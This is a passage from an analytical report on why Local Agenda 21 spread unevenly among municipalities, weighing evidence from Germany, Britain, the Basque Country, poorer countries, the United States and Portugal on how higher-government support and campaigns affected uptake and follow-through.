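Size is difficult to separate from the other causes because a large city usually has more money, specialised staff and earlier projects than a small town. In Germany, it may also have had a more generous state government. North Rhine-Westphalia had unusually large municipalities and began paying them for related work in 1996, so its high uptake could be due to either size or funding. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare towns of similar size and wealth in states that offered different amounts of help.

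## How much did support from higher government matter?

Echebarria and colleagues argue that Local Agenda 21 could reach most of a country's municipalities only if a provincial, regional or national government promoted it. They distinguish three kinds of process. In an "isolated" process, higher government leaves councils to act alone. In a "supported" process, it offers them money, staff, advice or a long-term public commitment. In a "connected" process, several levels of government join the councils and outside experts in a single network. They expect the connected process to work best.

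Support from higher government is S in the inequality for a council's decision, but it can also lower the cost C and the risk R. A grant pays for part of the plan. A regional government's public commitment for years ahead gives a mayor some assurance that there will be money to carry the plan out. Small sums may be enough. Echebarria and colleagues cite studies from the Netherlands, France, Ireland and Italy in which grants mattered even though they covered little of the cost.

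If support from higher government mattered, municipalities that received more of it should have been more active than similar ones that received less. Activity within the same municipality should also have risen when support arrived and fallen when it stopped.

### Early national pushes

In Sweden and the United Kingdom, the national associations of local authorities began promoting Local Agenda 21 in 1993, a year after the Rio summit. The German associations showed much less interest, according to Kern and colleagues. The Swedish government also offered subsidies, and by early 1996 every Swedish municipality had started work on Local Agenda 21. This fits the claim that support from higher government mattered, but Swedish municipalities were also large, autonomous and experienced, so we can't tell from Sweden how much the support added.

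Some of the Swedish money later worked against the programme. Local Agenda 21 called for long-term strategies, but a large national investment scheme paid for individual projects. Echebarria and colleagues report that municipalities turned to physical projects and did less planning, and that a growing number had no activities for citizens to take part in.

The Dutch government also paid its municipalities, yet only about a fifth of them appear in ICLEI's second survey. Officials may have doubted that they needed the programme, and a subsidy has little effect on councils that see no benefit in the work it funds.

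The British campaign started with the councils' own associations, and higher government contributed little to the early push. *Local Agenda 21 in the United Kingdom* (Hughes, 2000), written after a study visit for New Zealand's parliamentary environment commissioner, describes how the campaign worked. The associations gave the job to the Local Government Management Board, where a unit of two or three permanent staff wrote guides, trained councillors and officials, and surveyed councils on their progress. From 1994 the unit also ran a network of Local Agenda 21 coordinators from the councils. The Department of the Environment paid some of the cost, but the Conservative government of the time otherwise gave limited support.

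That changed when Tony Blair became prime minister in May 1997. The next month, at a special session of the United Nations General Assembly in New York, he praised British councils for their record on Local Agenda 21 and said he wanted all of them to adopt a strategy by 2000, according to a minister's written answer in Hansard, the official record of Parliament (*HC Deb 09 July 1997 vol 297 c498W*, 1997). IISD, a research institute that covered the session, reported that he promised only to encourage councils.

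The target was voluntary. Environment minister Michael Meacher confirmed in Hansard's *HC Deb 29 July 1997 vol 299 cc192-3W* (1997) that no organisation had to take on Agenda 21. His colleague Angela Eagle had already told Parliament that the government would avoid a "co-ordinating" role because the programme's strength came from local cooperation.

Ministers did apply some pressure, however. In January 1998 they and the local government bodies published a guide to writing a strategy. By June they had issued 10,000 copies and were about to hold regional seminars, aimed particularly at councils without a strategy, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 03 June 1998 vol 313 cc476-84* (1998). Hughes adds that central government and the Local Government Association wrote jointly to councils that were falling behind.

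After a survey in late 1998, about 67% of councils were expected to have a strategy by the deadline. More than 93% of councils in England and Wales had one by the end of 2000, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard's *HC Deb 19 December 2003 vol 416 cc89-90W* (2003).

The pressure probably persuaded some reluctant councils, but it is hard to say how many. Most had been involved since the middle of the decade, so Blair's target may mainly have got them to finish a document. Councils also knew that the law would soon require them to write a broader community strategy, which a 1998 white paper had proposed and the Local Government Act 2000 made a duty. That gave them less reason to refuse to write a similar strategy for Local Agenda 21.

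The 93% figure also doesn't measure the quality of the strategies. In February 2001 Meacher said that performance indicators would formally test whether strategies followed the government's guidance (Hansard, *HC Deb 28 February 2001 vol 363 cc686-7W*, 2001). By the end of 2003 the government was saying that it had made no formal assessment, because the strategies were voluntary.

Hughes thought New Zealand lacked nearly everything that had helped Local Agenda 21 in Britain. It had little money for the programme, no national strategy for sustainable development and few prominent supporters. A 1994 trial with five councils had led to little. Yet Alebon and Klinsky list 37 Local Agenda 21 processes in New Zealand, which had fewer than a hundred local authorities. Either the survey's count was generous or a fair number of councils could respond without much support from higher government.

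### National campaigns

In ICLEI's second survey, 18 of the 113 participating countries had a national campaign, and those 18 accounted for 41% of all Local Agenda 21 processes. Alebon and Klinsky conclude that national campaigns are directly associated with high numbers of processes. The European figures show that this pattern depends heavily on one country.

| European countries | Number | Processes | Average per country |
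|---|---|---|---|
| With a national campaign | 8 | 2,011 | 251 |
| Without one | 28 | 3,281 | 117 |
| Without one, leaving out Germany | 27 | 1,239 | 46 |

Germany must have been one of the countries without a campaign, because its 2,042 processes alone exceed the total for the eight campaign countries. Campaign countries averaged about twice as many processes as the others when Germany is included, and more than five times as many when it is excluded.

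Comparing medians avoids having to decide whether to exclude Germany. The five Nordic countries, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Italy have exactly 2,011 processes between them, so they are probably the eight campaign countries. If so, the median was 286 processes in countries with a campaign and 28 in those without.

That gap is large, but campaigns may not have caused it. The countries without a campaign include most of formerly communist Europe, where councils had far less money than in Scandinavia. Associations may also have launched campaigns because their members were already interested. And associations that ran campaigns knew more about what councils were doing and had more reason to report high numbers.

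Counting processes per country also favours countries with many municipalities. Iceland has few, so its total of 37 processes does not show that its campaign had little effect.

The growth between ICLEI's two surveys is harder to reconcile with the claim. Rok and Kuhn report that in 1997 more than 80% of activity was in 20 countries with established or emerging campaigns. By the second survey, the campaign countries' share had halved. Taken at face value, these figures mean that countries without a campaign accounted for about three quarters of the growth. Definitions may explain part of this, since "emerging" could be read broadly and a country whose campaign had ended would have changed groups. But much of the growth was in Germany, which had no national campaign at either date unless ICLEI counted an emerging one in 1997.

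Germany counts against the idea that Local Agenda 21 needed a national campaign to spread, but less against the broader claim that support from higher government mattered, because several German states promoted the programme themselves.

### The German states

German municipalities share a constitution and a national government, so comparing states avoids many of the differences that complicate comparisons between countries. Kern and colleagues studied North Rhine-Westphalia, Bavaria, Thuringia and Berlin closely, and reported on Saxony-Anhalt, which came last.

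| State | Municipalities with a resolution, July 2004 | Support from the state |
|---|---|---|
| North Rhine-Westphalia | 63% | €0.21 per inhabitant a year from 1996 to 2003, mainly for cooperation with poorer countries; €3 million a year from 2000 for environmental education and Local Agenda 21; an independent advice agency from 1996 |
| Bavaria | 31% | Grants of up to €52,000 for model projects; an advice centre inside the state environment office from 1997 |
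| Thuringia | 17% | About €500,000 a year from 2000; a state-wide advice agency from 1999 to 2002; four regional offices from 1999 |
| Saxony-Anhalt | Under 2% | Comparatively little |

The states that helped early did best and the one that helped least did worst, which fits the claim. But the states' average municipal size falls in the same order, and Thuringia's municipalities averaged about 2,400 inhabitants, even fewer than Bavaria's.

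A municipality's size also affects what a payment per inhabitant can buy. At €0.21 a head, an average municipality in North Rhine-Westphalia, with 45,600 inhabitants, received about €9,600 a year, which would cover some meetings and a brochure but not a full-time expert. At the same rate, an average municipality in Thuringia would have received €500. Thuringia's actual budget also comes to about €0.21 per inhabitant, so North Rhine-Westphalia's basic payment was no higher per head, but it started four years earlier and went to towns big enough to use it.

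Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia were both rich and both began to help early, so the gap between them probably owes more to the size of their municipalities than to state support. Comparing only small municipalities gives better evidence, and a rough comparison using figures from Kern and colleagues removes most of the gap. In North Rhine-Westphalia, 22 of about 57 municipalities with fewer than 10,000 inhabitants had passed a resolution, or 39%. In Bavaria the share was between 23% and 35%, depending on how many of the larger towns had joined. The published count of 162 small Bavarian adopters cannot be right, because it leaves 475 resolutions for about 220 larger towns.

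Thuringia and Saxony-Anhalt are the best-matched pair of states. Both are in the east, with high unemployment and very small municipalities, but a municipality in Thuringia was at least eight times as likely to have a resolution as one in Saxony-Anhalt. Participation in Thuringia also grew after the state began to help, from 103 active local authorities and regions in 2000 to 182 cities, towns and counties with a resolution in 2004.

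Money cannot explain most of that growth, since Thuringia's start-up grants could fund only seven or eight local authorities a year. Advice is a more likely explanation. Kern and colleagues give much of the credit to transfer institutions such as Thuringia's state-wide agency and its regional offices. However, the association of Thuringian municipalities had helped to found the agency, so councils there may have been keener from the start.

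Transfer institutions took different forms. North Rhine-Westphalia's Agenda-Transfer was an independent agency that collected examples of good practice and connected local initiatives. Bavaria's KommA21 was part of the state administration, and Kern and colleagues think this helped it win mayors' trust. Local authority associations sat on its advisory board. Germany set up a national service agency only in 2002, just as growth was ending. Kern and colleagues found that membership in international city networks, such as ICLEI, did not explain the differences within Germany, which suggests that councils needed help from organisations closer to them.

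### Berlin's coordinators

The states differ in too many ways to draw a firm conclusion from comparing them. Berlin is useful because the same boroughs can be compared with and without support.

From 1997 to 2000, Berlin had 48 Local Agenda 21 coordinators, two in each of the 23 boroughs and two in a citywide office. They had been unemployed, and the federal employment agency subsidised their jobs. The scheme cost about €600,000 a year, or €0.18 per inhabitant. Kern and colleagues cite a 1999 evaluation which confirmed that the coordinators had increased activity.

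When the money ended after three years, most of the activity collapsed as quickly as it had begun. The city government and the boroughs each held the other responsible for continuing the work, and neither could pay for it. The city kept three and a half posts in its central office, but in many boroughs very little happened after that.

This is better evidence for the effect of support than any count of resolutions, though there was no comparison group. Some of the decline may have had another cause, because volunteers in the boroughs were already discouraged by how slowly the city administration acted. The coordinators' work lasted as long as their salaries did, and the boroughs did not take it over. All 23 resolutions formally remained in place, so a survey that counted adopters would have missed the collapse.

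Support from above had a different weakness in Hamburg, where the city's political leadership started the process. Kern and colleagues say that this helped at first but that the process never won broad support among residents. Local environmental and development groups started Berlin's process, but that did not guarantee that the work would last either.

### The Basque network

Echebarria and colleagues' main evidence for a connected process is the Basque Country, in northern Spain. The region seemed unlikely to adopt Local Agenda 21 widely, because more than three quarters of its 250 municipalities had fewer than 3,000 inhabitants, most had little experience of sustainable development, and Spain's central government offered almost no help.

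In 2000 the Basque government brought nine councils together in a pilot project. Each worked with a consultant and then met the others to compare experiences. Six more groups followed in 2002, this time made up of neighbouring municipalities with similar problems. In December of that year, the 16 municipalities that had made the most progress formed a permanent network, Udalsarea 21. Echebarria and colleagues describe these beginnings in their survey of the Spanish regions.

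The members brought different things to the network:

- The municipalities knew local conditions.
- IHOBE, a public environmental company, provided information and training and handled coordination and administration.
- Consultants assessed each municipality's situation, drafted action plans and set up ways to consult residents.
- The Basque government and the three provincial councils led the work and paid for measures in the finished plans.
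- EUDEL, the association of Basque municipalities, helped to agree each step in building the network.

The money for measures directly addressed councils' fear of promising residents a plan they could not afford. The Basque president had also signed a public commitment to sustainability in 2001, and a strategy running to 2020 followed. Every year he presided over a ceremony for councils that had finished their plans, where he greeted each mayor in person.

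The share of Basque municipalities carrying out a plan rose from 1% in 2002 to 55% in 2006, when another 34% were designing one. All those with more than 5,000 inhabitants were carrying out a plan by then. At least 75 of the municipalities carrying out plans must have had fewer than 3,000 inhabitants, because there were too few larger ones to account for the total. Small municipalities could evidently do the work if somebody else supplied the expertise and much of the money.

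The size of the grants does not seem to have made the difference. In the survey of Spanish regions, the Basque grant was about €12,000 per council, the same as in Madrid and Asturias and less than in Galicia. The Basque total of about €409,000 was €0.19 per inhabitant, close to what Berlin and Thuringia spent each year. The Basque Country differed in combining training, consultants, money for carrying out plans and a visible political commitment. Elsewhere in Spain, different levels of government each developed their own sustainability indicators, so councils had too much of some kinds of help and too little of others.

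Echebarria and colleagues acknowledge that this is a single case. The first figure makes the growth look more sudden than it was, because it leaves out councils that were still designing their plans in 2002. The Basque provinces collect most of their own taxes, which few other Spanish regions can do, so they may have found it easier to keep such promises. By 2012 almost half of all Spanish municipalities had an active process, most of them outside this network. The network may have worked faster than other kinds of support, but evidence from one region cannot show that the other kinds would have failed.

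Two other cases count against a strict version of the claim. The regional government of Aragon did nothing for Local Agenda 21, yet Echebarria and colleagues found its municipalities, including the capital, Zaragoza, making good progress. Portugal's government offered no clear support, and Echebarria and colleagues describe Local Agenda 21 processes there as virtually nonexistent. But in ICLEI's second survey, the share of municipalities taking part was about twice as high in Portugal as in Spain, where several regions were paying grants.

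### Four routes of spread

Political scientists often distinguish four ways a policy spreads from one government to another: coercion, competition, learning and imitation. Higher government can use any of them, so the finding that its support mattered does not show how that support worked.

Coercion means that a higher authority orders adoption or makes those who refuse worse off. No government in these cases ordered councils to adopt a Local Agenda 21. The closest any came was the British duty to write a community strategy, which began as the voluntary campaign ended. Attaching conditions to funding is a milder form of coercion. Many Spanish councils had to sign the Aalborg Charter or a regional pledge to qualify for a subsidy, but they could turn the subsidy down.

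Councils that compete with each other adopt policies to gain an advantage or avoid falling behind. They usually compete for investors or taxpayers, and a sustainability plan was unlikely to attract many of either. Some governments created their own contests instead. Bavaria gave awards for Local Agenda 21 through competitions in 2000 and 2002, and Thuringia held a competition in 2001. A prize may reward councils that are already active, but it offers little to those without staff to prepare an entry.

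Councils learn from others when they use their experience to decide whether a policy is worthwhile or how to carry it out. Transfer institutions and the Basque groups mostly taught councils how to carry it out. There was little evidence on whether the plans worked, because few had run long enough to show results. The German record also suggests that councils paid little attention to such evidence. Activity in Berlin, where the country's first process began, collapsed after 2000, yet councils elsewhere kept passing new resolutions at a fast rate for another two years.

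A council that imitates others doesn't need such evidence. It adopts because they have, especially if it respects them. Echebarria and colleagues argue that the number and prestige of adopters mattered a great deal, and the Basque president's ceremony made joining more prestigious. N represents this influence in the inequality.

Growth in Germany stopped with more than four fifths of municipalities still outside. If imitation alone had been strong enough, growth should have continued as more councils joined. For a village with no spare staff, the example of 2,000 other councils was not enough to justify the work. The Basque network reached many such places because it reduced the burden of taking part while also raising its prestige.

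## Why was uptake low in the United States and in poorer countries?

Few municipalities in poorer countries could count on help like the Basque government's. In ICLEI's second survey, 28 low-income countries had 183 Local Agenda 21 processes in total, only slightly more than Australia's 176. The United States, which could have afforded such help, had only 87.

### Obstacles in poorer countries

ICLEI asked municipalities what stood in their way and grouped the answers by national income per head.

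| Country group | Processes, 2002 survey | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Low income (up to $755 a year) | 183 in 28 countries | Money, national support, expertise and information |
| Middle income ($756 to $9,265) | 833 in 57 countries | Money, national support, community interest |
| High income (above $9,265) | 5,400 in 28 countries | Money, community interest, cooperation between departments, then national support |

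Lack of money was the top complaint in every group, so the answers alone do not explain why poor countries had so few processes. The complaint may also have meant different things in different places. A council in a rich country might be unable to pay for everything in its plan, while one in a poor country might be unable to pay anyone to write a plan.

A lack of expertise is the obstacle that sets the poorest countries apart. In the inequality for a council's decision, it raises the cost C, because the council must train somebody or hire a consultant before it can begin. A lack of national support leaves S close to zero. Alebon and Klinsky report that municipalities in Africa and Latin America also complained of weak links with international organisations. These municipalities may have been looking abroad for the help that European councils expected from their own governments.

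The expected benefit B was also a problem. In ICLEI's survey, 34% of municipalities in developing countries put economic development first in their Local Agenda 21, compared with 10% in rich countries. Only 17% focused on the environment. Municipalities at every income level thought economic policy was the hardest field to change without other levels of government, and environmental policy the easiest. A poor town therefore had the least control over what it most wanted from the programme. Latin American municipalities asked for more powers, and Rok and Kuhn report that they complained of slow decentralisation.

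All these answers come from municipalities that replied to a questionnaire about Local Agenda 21, and most of them were taking part in the programme. Only 36 were African and 28 Latin American. Municipalities that never took part may have had other reasons, including never having heard of it.

### What donors and national programmes changed

Turkey is an example of how much one donor could increase uptake. In 1997, a regional association of local governments began a project to spread Local Agenda 21 there, with support from Capacity 21, a United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) scheme. ICLEI reports that by 2001 the project had 48 cities and five associations of municipalities as partners. Nearly all of the 50 processes that the survey counted in Turkey probably belonged to this project.

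Donors also affected which activity ICLEI knew about. Alebon and Klinsky point out that much of the available information about Local Agenda 21 in the Middle East came from programmes that Capacity 21 and other development agencies supported. A town working without a donor was therefore less likely to be counted.

Local Agenda 21 spread somewhat in Peru without help from the central government. The Cities for Life Forum, which brought together municipalities, universities, businesses and non-governmental organisations, began work in 1996 and became the country's national campaign. The number of Local Agenda 21 processes rose from 2 to 15, which ICLEI attributes to supportive mayors, steady public participation and successful local projects. Universities and voluntary groups could evidently supply some of the missing expertise, although 15 is a small number for a country of Peru's size.

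Of the 18 countries with a national campaign, only Mongolia was in the low-income group, where such campaigns might have mattered most. Mongolia had 22 Local Agenda 21 processes, the second-highest total in that group after Zimbabwe's 39.

### South Africa and Zimbabwe

South Africa had the only national campaign in Africa and received foreign money for training, yet the survey lists just 20 Local Agenda 21 processes there, about half as many as in neighbouring Zimbabwe, which had no national campaign.

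Durban was the first South African city to take on Local Agenda 21, in 1994. Roberts and Diederichs (2001), in *A summary of Durban's Local Agenda 21 programme*, describe what held it back. Their account is frank, though Roberts had managed the programme from the start. The city's environmental branch had few staff and little money, and it often had to pause the work for something more urgent. Because an environmental office ran the programme, others in the city saw it as "green" and even as opposed to development, and politicians gave it little sustained support.

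The programme's content did not justify that reputation. Its first product was a report on 17 subjects, including housing, health, violence and the city's finances. Communities then chose five priorities from it, including peace and safety, water and sanitation, and housing.

The end of apartheid made councils more open to new ideas, but it also began years of reorganisation in local government. The metropolitan council worked with a development bank and outside consultants to draw up a plan for carrying out the city's first environmental policy. The plan called for a larger environmental branch. Roberts and Diederichs report that some other departments strongly opposed the expansion because they feared a rival centre of power.

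The American aid agency USAID paid for a training programme that addressed the shortage of expertise. A team at the University of Cape Town designed four- to five-day courses for officials and community representatives, and other universities and colleges helped teach the courses. The university's own account, *Training communities and politicians in sustainable development* (2002), reports at least one course in each of the nine provinces. It also mentions community projects in some provinces that applied what the courses taught, but does not give the number of councils that went on to start a Local Agenda 21.

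Zimbabwe had almost nothing in place at the start. According to its government's report in the United Nations' *National Implementation of Agenda 21* (1997), five of the country's 22 urban authorities replied to a questionnaire from ICLEI. Three of them had what they called a Local Agenda 21, which amounted to an environmental policy, and none had consulted its residents. Only Harare's council had passed a motion to adopt the idea. Local authorities asked for training because few of them understood what a Local Agenda 21 should contain.

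Zimbabwe may not have had a single process that met ICLEI's own criteria at that time, so it is surprising that the total was 39 five years later. That total is also well above 22, which suggests that many of the newcomers were rural districts.

The associations that answered ICLEI's survey may have reached the total of 39 by counting districts in a separate programme. In the 1990s, Zimbabwe's government introduced district environmental action plans to carry out Agenda 21 in rural areas. UNDP paid for the work, and the conservation organisation IUCN gave technical advice.

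The programme would not be evidence of much local enthusiasm. Residents mostly asked for development projects, but conservation goals came first once work began. Officials did not build the finished plans into ordinary development planning, and the programme remained dependent on donors.

South Africa's total, by contrast, probably leaves out similar planning done under another name. Its municipalities must write an Integrated Development Plan, which has legal force and overrides their other development plans. A council that had to consult residents and set priorities for this plan had little reason to write a separate one for Local Agenda 21. We therefore can't conclude from the two totals that South Africa's campaign failed, or that Zimbabwe did better without one.

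### Campaigns in Japan, South Korea and Australia

According to ICLEI, the six Asia-Pacific countries with national campaigns had a combined 89 Local Agenda 21 processes in 1997 and 529 in the second survey. Australia, South Korea and Japan accounted for 458 of the 529. The region's eleven countries without national campaigns had 145 between them.

A campaign did not guarantee many Local Agenda 21 processes. China also had one, but only 25 processes, about as many as Sri Lanka or Mongolia. Australia, South Korea and Japan were much richer than these three countries, so their councils were better able to use what a campaign offered. ICLEI nevertheless classed South Korea as middle-income, and it accounted for about a fifth of that group's processes.

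In its 1993 national action plan, Japan promised municipalities money and technical help. The number of Local Agenda 21s in the country grew from 26 in 1996 to 110 in 2001. These included nearly all the prefectures and large cities, so the campaign evidently reached the authorities with the most staff and left out most small towns.

South Korea had roughly 250 local governments at the time, counting provinces as well as municipalities, so its 172 Local Agenda 21 processes covered about 70% of them, close to Norway's share. About a quarter of Australia's roughly 700 councils took part.

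Some of these plans were narrower than Chapter 28 intended. Most of the municipalities in the region that answered the survey were Japanese or South Korean. Of all the region's respondents, 55% made environmental protection their main theme, and only 28% gave equal weight to economic, social and environmental needs. Pinto and colleagues left purely environmental plans out of their Portuguese count, so they might have excluded many of these. ICLEI adds that Japanese authorities concentrated on producing the plan, sometimes involving residents too little and showing too little interest in carrying it out.

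### The United States before the opposition

Eighty-seven processes is very few for a country with tens of thousands of local governments. Organised hostility cannot explain the low number, because the survey took place about a decade before Agenda 21 became a national political issue.

Agenda 21 had support from both parties in 1992. President George H. W. Bush, a Republican, endorsed it in Rio, and members of Congress from both parties spoke in favour of a resolution to carry it out. The next year President Bill Clinton set up a council of business, government, environmental, labour and civil rights leaders to recommend a national plan for sustainable development. The council reported in 1996, and its mandate ended in 1999.

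None of this gave towns much reason to start a Local Agenda 21. The council advised the president, and no national campaign offered municipalities training or money for one. Alebon and Klinsky found that North American processes had developed without the support of large national or regional programmes. Like municipalities elsewhere, those that replied complained of too little money and national support. They also complained of too little power to make decisions.

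American towns had plenty to plan for. More than 90% named land use as a priority and more than 80% named transport, because many were trying to manage rapid growth. But no campaign promoted the United Nations' name for this work, Local Agenda 21, so towns gained nothing by using it.

### The opposition to Agenda 21

The John Birch Society, a right-wing group, described Agenda 21 as a disguised plot to end individual freedom and set up a world government. Activists in the Tea Party, a conservative movement that emerged in 2009, similarly claimed that the United Nations meant to abolish property rights, override American sovereignty and force people to move into cities. The broadcaster Glenn Beck alleged a conspiracy to cut the world's population by 85%.

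Opponents who made these claims also had a more reasonable objection. Planning rules can stop people from building on their own land and lower its value, so opponents thought the rules should come from people whom local voters could remove. They believed that an international document the Senate had never voted on was shaping local policy through professional networks, model plans and grant conditions. Calling the document non-binding did not answer this objection, since a recommendation can influence officials without binding them.

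Agenda 21 gave the United Nations no power over land. Owners had to obey a zoning rule only because a local or state body had passed it under American law, and that body could repeal it. Agenda 21 could still influence officials, because it gave planners a common vocabulary and a procedure to copy, and ICLEI existed partly to spread both. Nothing in the document supported the claims about forced moves or a smaller population. Chapter 28 asked councils to consult their residents, which should have given opponents more chances to object.

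The opposition reached national politics in 2012. The Republican National Committee passed a resolution against Agenda 21, and the party's platform rejected it as "erosive of American sovereignty". Alabama's legislature unanimously passed a law banning policies traceable to Agenda 21 that restrict private property without due process. The United States Constitution already forbids states from taking property without due process, so the ban added little protection.

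Most bills of this kind failed, often because they were so broad. A Texas proposal could have cut off money for the Boy Scouts and 4-H, a youth organisation. Arizona's chamber of commerce and the mayor of Phoenix opposed a bill there, which failed in 2012. Missouri's governor vetoed another in 2013. But Tennessee passed such a law as recently as 2023.

The effect on local planning is harder to judge than the record in the legislatures. Activists invoked Agenda 21 in fights over land conservation, cycle lanes and public transport hubs. They also pressed councils to leave ICLEI, and some did. But a council that dropped a plan might have done so anyway, because it was short of money or residents disliked the project.

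When the American Planning Association polled 1,300 voters in June 2012, 85% did not know enough about Agenda 21 to say whether they supported it, 9% supported it and 6% opposed it. Even a small group can fill a planning meeting that few others attend, so opponents may have had disproportionate influence on particular projects. Their opposition also gave councils a good reason to avoid the name.

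### Work under other names

ICLEI's membership suggests that American interest in local sustainability was much wider than the count of 87. Around the time of the Republican resolution, more than 500 of its roughly 1,200 members worldwide were American. Australia came second with 88, although it had twice as many Local Agenda 21 processes as the United States in the 2002 survey. A town could join ICLEI without writing a plan with residents, so these figures don't show how many American towns did the equivalent of a Local Agenda 21. They do make it likely that much of the activity took place without that label.

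Surveys could miss local progress elsewhere too, and not only where councils had renamed their Local Agenda 21. Rok and Kuhn mention cities, particularly in Asia, that did well on environmental and economic measures without following anything like the original process.

But counting all such work would make the category too broad. Rok and Kuhn's 2012 review included any purposeful, long-term activity across several sectors that aimed to move a place towards sustainability, and it did not define "sustainability". By that standard, a plan that officials and a few companies drew up without any public meetings would count.

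## What happened after municipalities signed up?

Few countries collected reliable data on their municipalities' sustainability plans, as ICLEI observed in 2012. Portugal is an exception because Pinto and colleagues compiled a record that runs from the first adoption in 1997 to the last in 2011.

### Portugal's late boom

By the end of 2002, only three of Portugal's 308 municipalities had started a Local Agenda 21. All three (Cascais, Oeiras and Odivelas) were in the Lisbon area and had more than 100,000 inhabitants and strong international ties. The total then rose to 85 (28%) in 2006 and 144 (47%) in 2011, and most of the newcomers had outside help.

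| | Plans begun 2003–2006 | Plans begun 2007–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 82 | 59 |
| Had outside funding, mostly European | 48% | 59% |
| Started through a regional network of municipalities | 63% | about half |
| Used consultants or a university | 95% | 83% |

The three kinds of help were connected. The networks mainly applied for European grants and managed them, and consultants or universities did much of the work on the plans. Some councils also expected a Local Agenda 21 to improve their chances of winning other European money from 2007. In 2009, the busiest of the later years, 21 of the 23 new plans had European funding.

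Municipalities paid for 52% of the plans begun between 2003 and 2006 from their ordinary budgets, so funding was not the only reason to join. Imitation probably mattered more towards the end, when most of the municipalities joining had fewer than 20,000 inhabitants. At a council meeting in Penacova in 2010, one official argued that the municipality should not wait any longer because many others had already acted.

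These figures cast doubt on ICLEI's second survey, which counted 27 processes in Portugal. Pinto and colleagues could find only two from that time. ICLEI may have included councils that had only made a commitment, or environmental plans that Pinto and colleagues left out. Some early processes may also have disappeared before 2006, when the Portuguese team built its first database. Portugal's apparent lead over Spain in the 2002 survey may not have been real.

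### What was left of the Portuguese plans

Only 32 of the 144 plans, or 22%, were still active when Pinto and colleagues last checked. Many had never been implemented. Of the 82 plans begun between 2003 and 2006, 11% had reached implementation by 2011 and another 2% had reached evaluation, about eleven municipalities in total. A further 52% had an action plan but had gone no further. The remaining third or so had not finished an action plan five to eight years after they began.

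This was partly because of how councils hired consultants. A contract usually ran for 24 months and covered the first three steps, up to the action plan. When it ended, the council had a plan but often nobody to carry it out. One mayor said in 2010 that the local plan was "not dead but moribund" because the outside team had gone. Another blamed a lack of money. Berlin's boroughs had run into the same problem when funding for their coordinators ended.

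The financial crisis also hit Portugal hard, and a voluntary programme was easy to cut, but few of the councils that started early had carried out even some of their plans before then. A plan begun in 2003 on a 24-month contract should have been ready by 2005, three years before the crisis.

Regional networks got more councils to start, but their plans were no more likely to last than others. About 10% of all Portuguese plans reached implementation or evaluation, and Pinto and colleagues found no difference between plans that networks promoted and those that single municipalities began. This counts against the view, based largely on the Basque case, that networks are the best way to sustain the programme.

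The Portuguese result has limits, though. Ten per cent of 144 is only about 14 plans, too few to reveal a moderate difference between the two groups. The networks also differed, since the Portuguese ones mostly won grants for drawing up plans, while the Basque one included governments that paid for measures in the finished plans. Portugal is therefore good evidence that a network can fail if its help ends once the plan is written, but weaker evidence against a network that keeps paying.

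Cascais and Oeiras, two of the first three adopters, still had active plans. Pinto and colleagues think these councils lasted because they had joined to learn from others rather than to win a grant. They conclude that rewards and pressure may bring in more councils without making the work last longer. Their explanation is plausible, but Cascais and Oeiras are large municipalities near the capital and had other advantages over a town of 10,000.

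### How much a web search can miss

Pinto and colleagues judged whether a plan was active by looking for an up-to-date presence on the internet. They searched each municipality's website for "LA21" and "local sustainability". If that produced nothing, they searched Google for the municipality's name and "Local Agenda 21". The method suited a programme meant to involve the public, because a municipality is unlikely to be consulting many residents on a plan they cannot find.

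A website check can miss active programs and count inactive ones. A small town might meet with its residents every month but never update its website, and a council that had renamed its plan or merged it into ordinary planning could look as if it had given up. A council could also keep an up-to-date web page for a plan that no one was working on. The first two errors seem more likely than the third, so the share of municipalities still doing some of the work was probably higher than 22%.

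This problem affects the figures for the steps less, because a council that evaluates its plan normally produces a report and has every reason to publish one that shows progress. Even if the search missed half of the municipalities that had reached implementation or evaluation, about three quarters of the plans from 2003 to 2006 would have stalled before reaching either step.

### A test with Spanish budgets

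A web page or report may also describe work that the council would have done without the programme. One way to check is to see whether councils that adopted Local Agenda 21 changed their spending. *Waste Management in the Spanish Municipalities* does this for waste, a common subject of Spanish action plans. It compares the 2002 and 2012 budgets of 149 municipalities that had signed up by 2002 with those of 6,353 that had not.

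Simply comparing the two groups in 2012 would prove little, because the municipalities that signed up already spent more on waste in 2002. The researchers used a method called difference in differences, which compares how much each group changed:

effect = (adopters in 2012 − adopters in 2002) − (others in 2012 − others in 2002)

Suppose that adopters' spending rose from €50 to €70 per resident by 2012, while other municipalities' spending rose from €30 to €42. The gap in 2012 is €28, but €20 of it existed at the start. Adopters' spending rose by €20 and the others' by €12, so the estimated effect is €8. This assumes that both groups' spending would have risen by the same amount without Local Agenda 21. The researchers also adjusted for each municipality's population and total budget.

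Across the whole sample, adopters increased their waste spending by more than other municipalities did, whether measured as total spending, spending per resident or share of the budget. The result weakened when the researchers compared municipalities of similar size. Among those with below-average populations, they found no statistically significant effect, meaning none they could confidently distinguish from chance. Among the larger ones, the effect was significant only for total spending. When they kept only municipalities with more than 10,000 inhabitants (137 adopters and 502 others), the effect on total spending was still positive but met only a looser standard of significance.

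The narrower comparison is more reliable because the full sample largely compares cities with villages. The adopters included all of Spain's biggest cities and no municipality below the median size. Waste budgets in cities and villages would probably have diverged even without Local Agenda 21. Spending rose mainly in larger places, while many small towns began to share waste services with neighbours or contract them out, which removed some of the cost from their own accounts.

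A change in the accounting rules adds to the uncertainty. The 2002 budget heading covered waste collection and street cleaning, while the 2012 headings also covered disposal and treatment. The researchers reply that the change applied to every municipality, but it may have added more to the budgets of cities that paid for treatment themselves than to those of villages that did not.

Another problem could have made the programme look less effective than it was. The comparison group consisted of municipalities that had not signed up by 2002, but many did so later. If ICLEI's 2012 count for Spain is right, at least 2,000 municipalities in that group had joined by then. Any effect the programme had on their budgets would shrink the measured difference between the two groups.

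This is modest evidence that larger municipalities spent some money on what they had promised. In an earlier Norwegian comparison, which the Spanish researchers cite, size mattered just as much but small municipalities did better, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. Higher spending is also not a result in itself, because a council can pay more for the same service, and a successful plan to cut waste might eventually lower the bill.

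### Easy measures and old work

*Sustainable development and climate change mitigation at the rural municipal level* (Feichtinger, Stickler and colleagues, 2021) examined what Austrian municipalities had done with Local Agenda 21 and three climate and energy programmes. Of the 498 municipalities (24% of the total) that had taken part in Local Agenda 21 at some time, 302 were still active. That share, about 61%, is nearly three times the Portuguese one, but the two are hard to compare. The Austrian figure came from the authorities responsible for the programme, and some Austrian processes ran for only a few months, so an inactive one may simply have finished.

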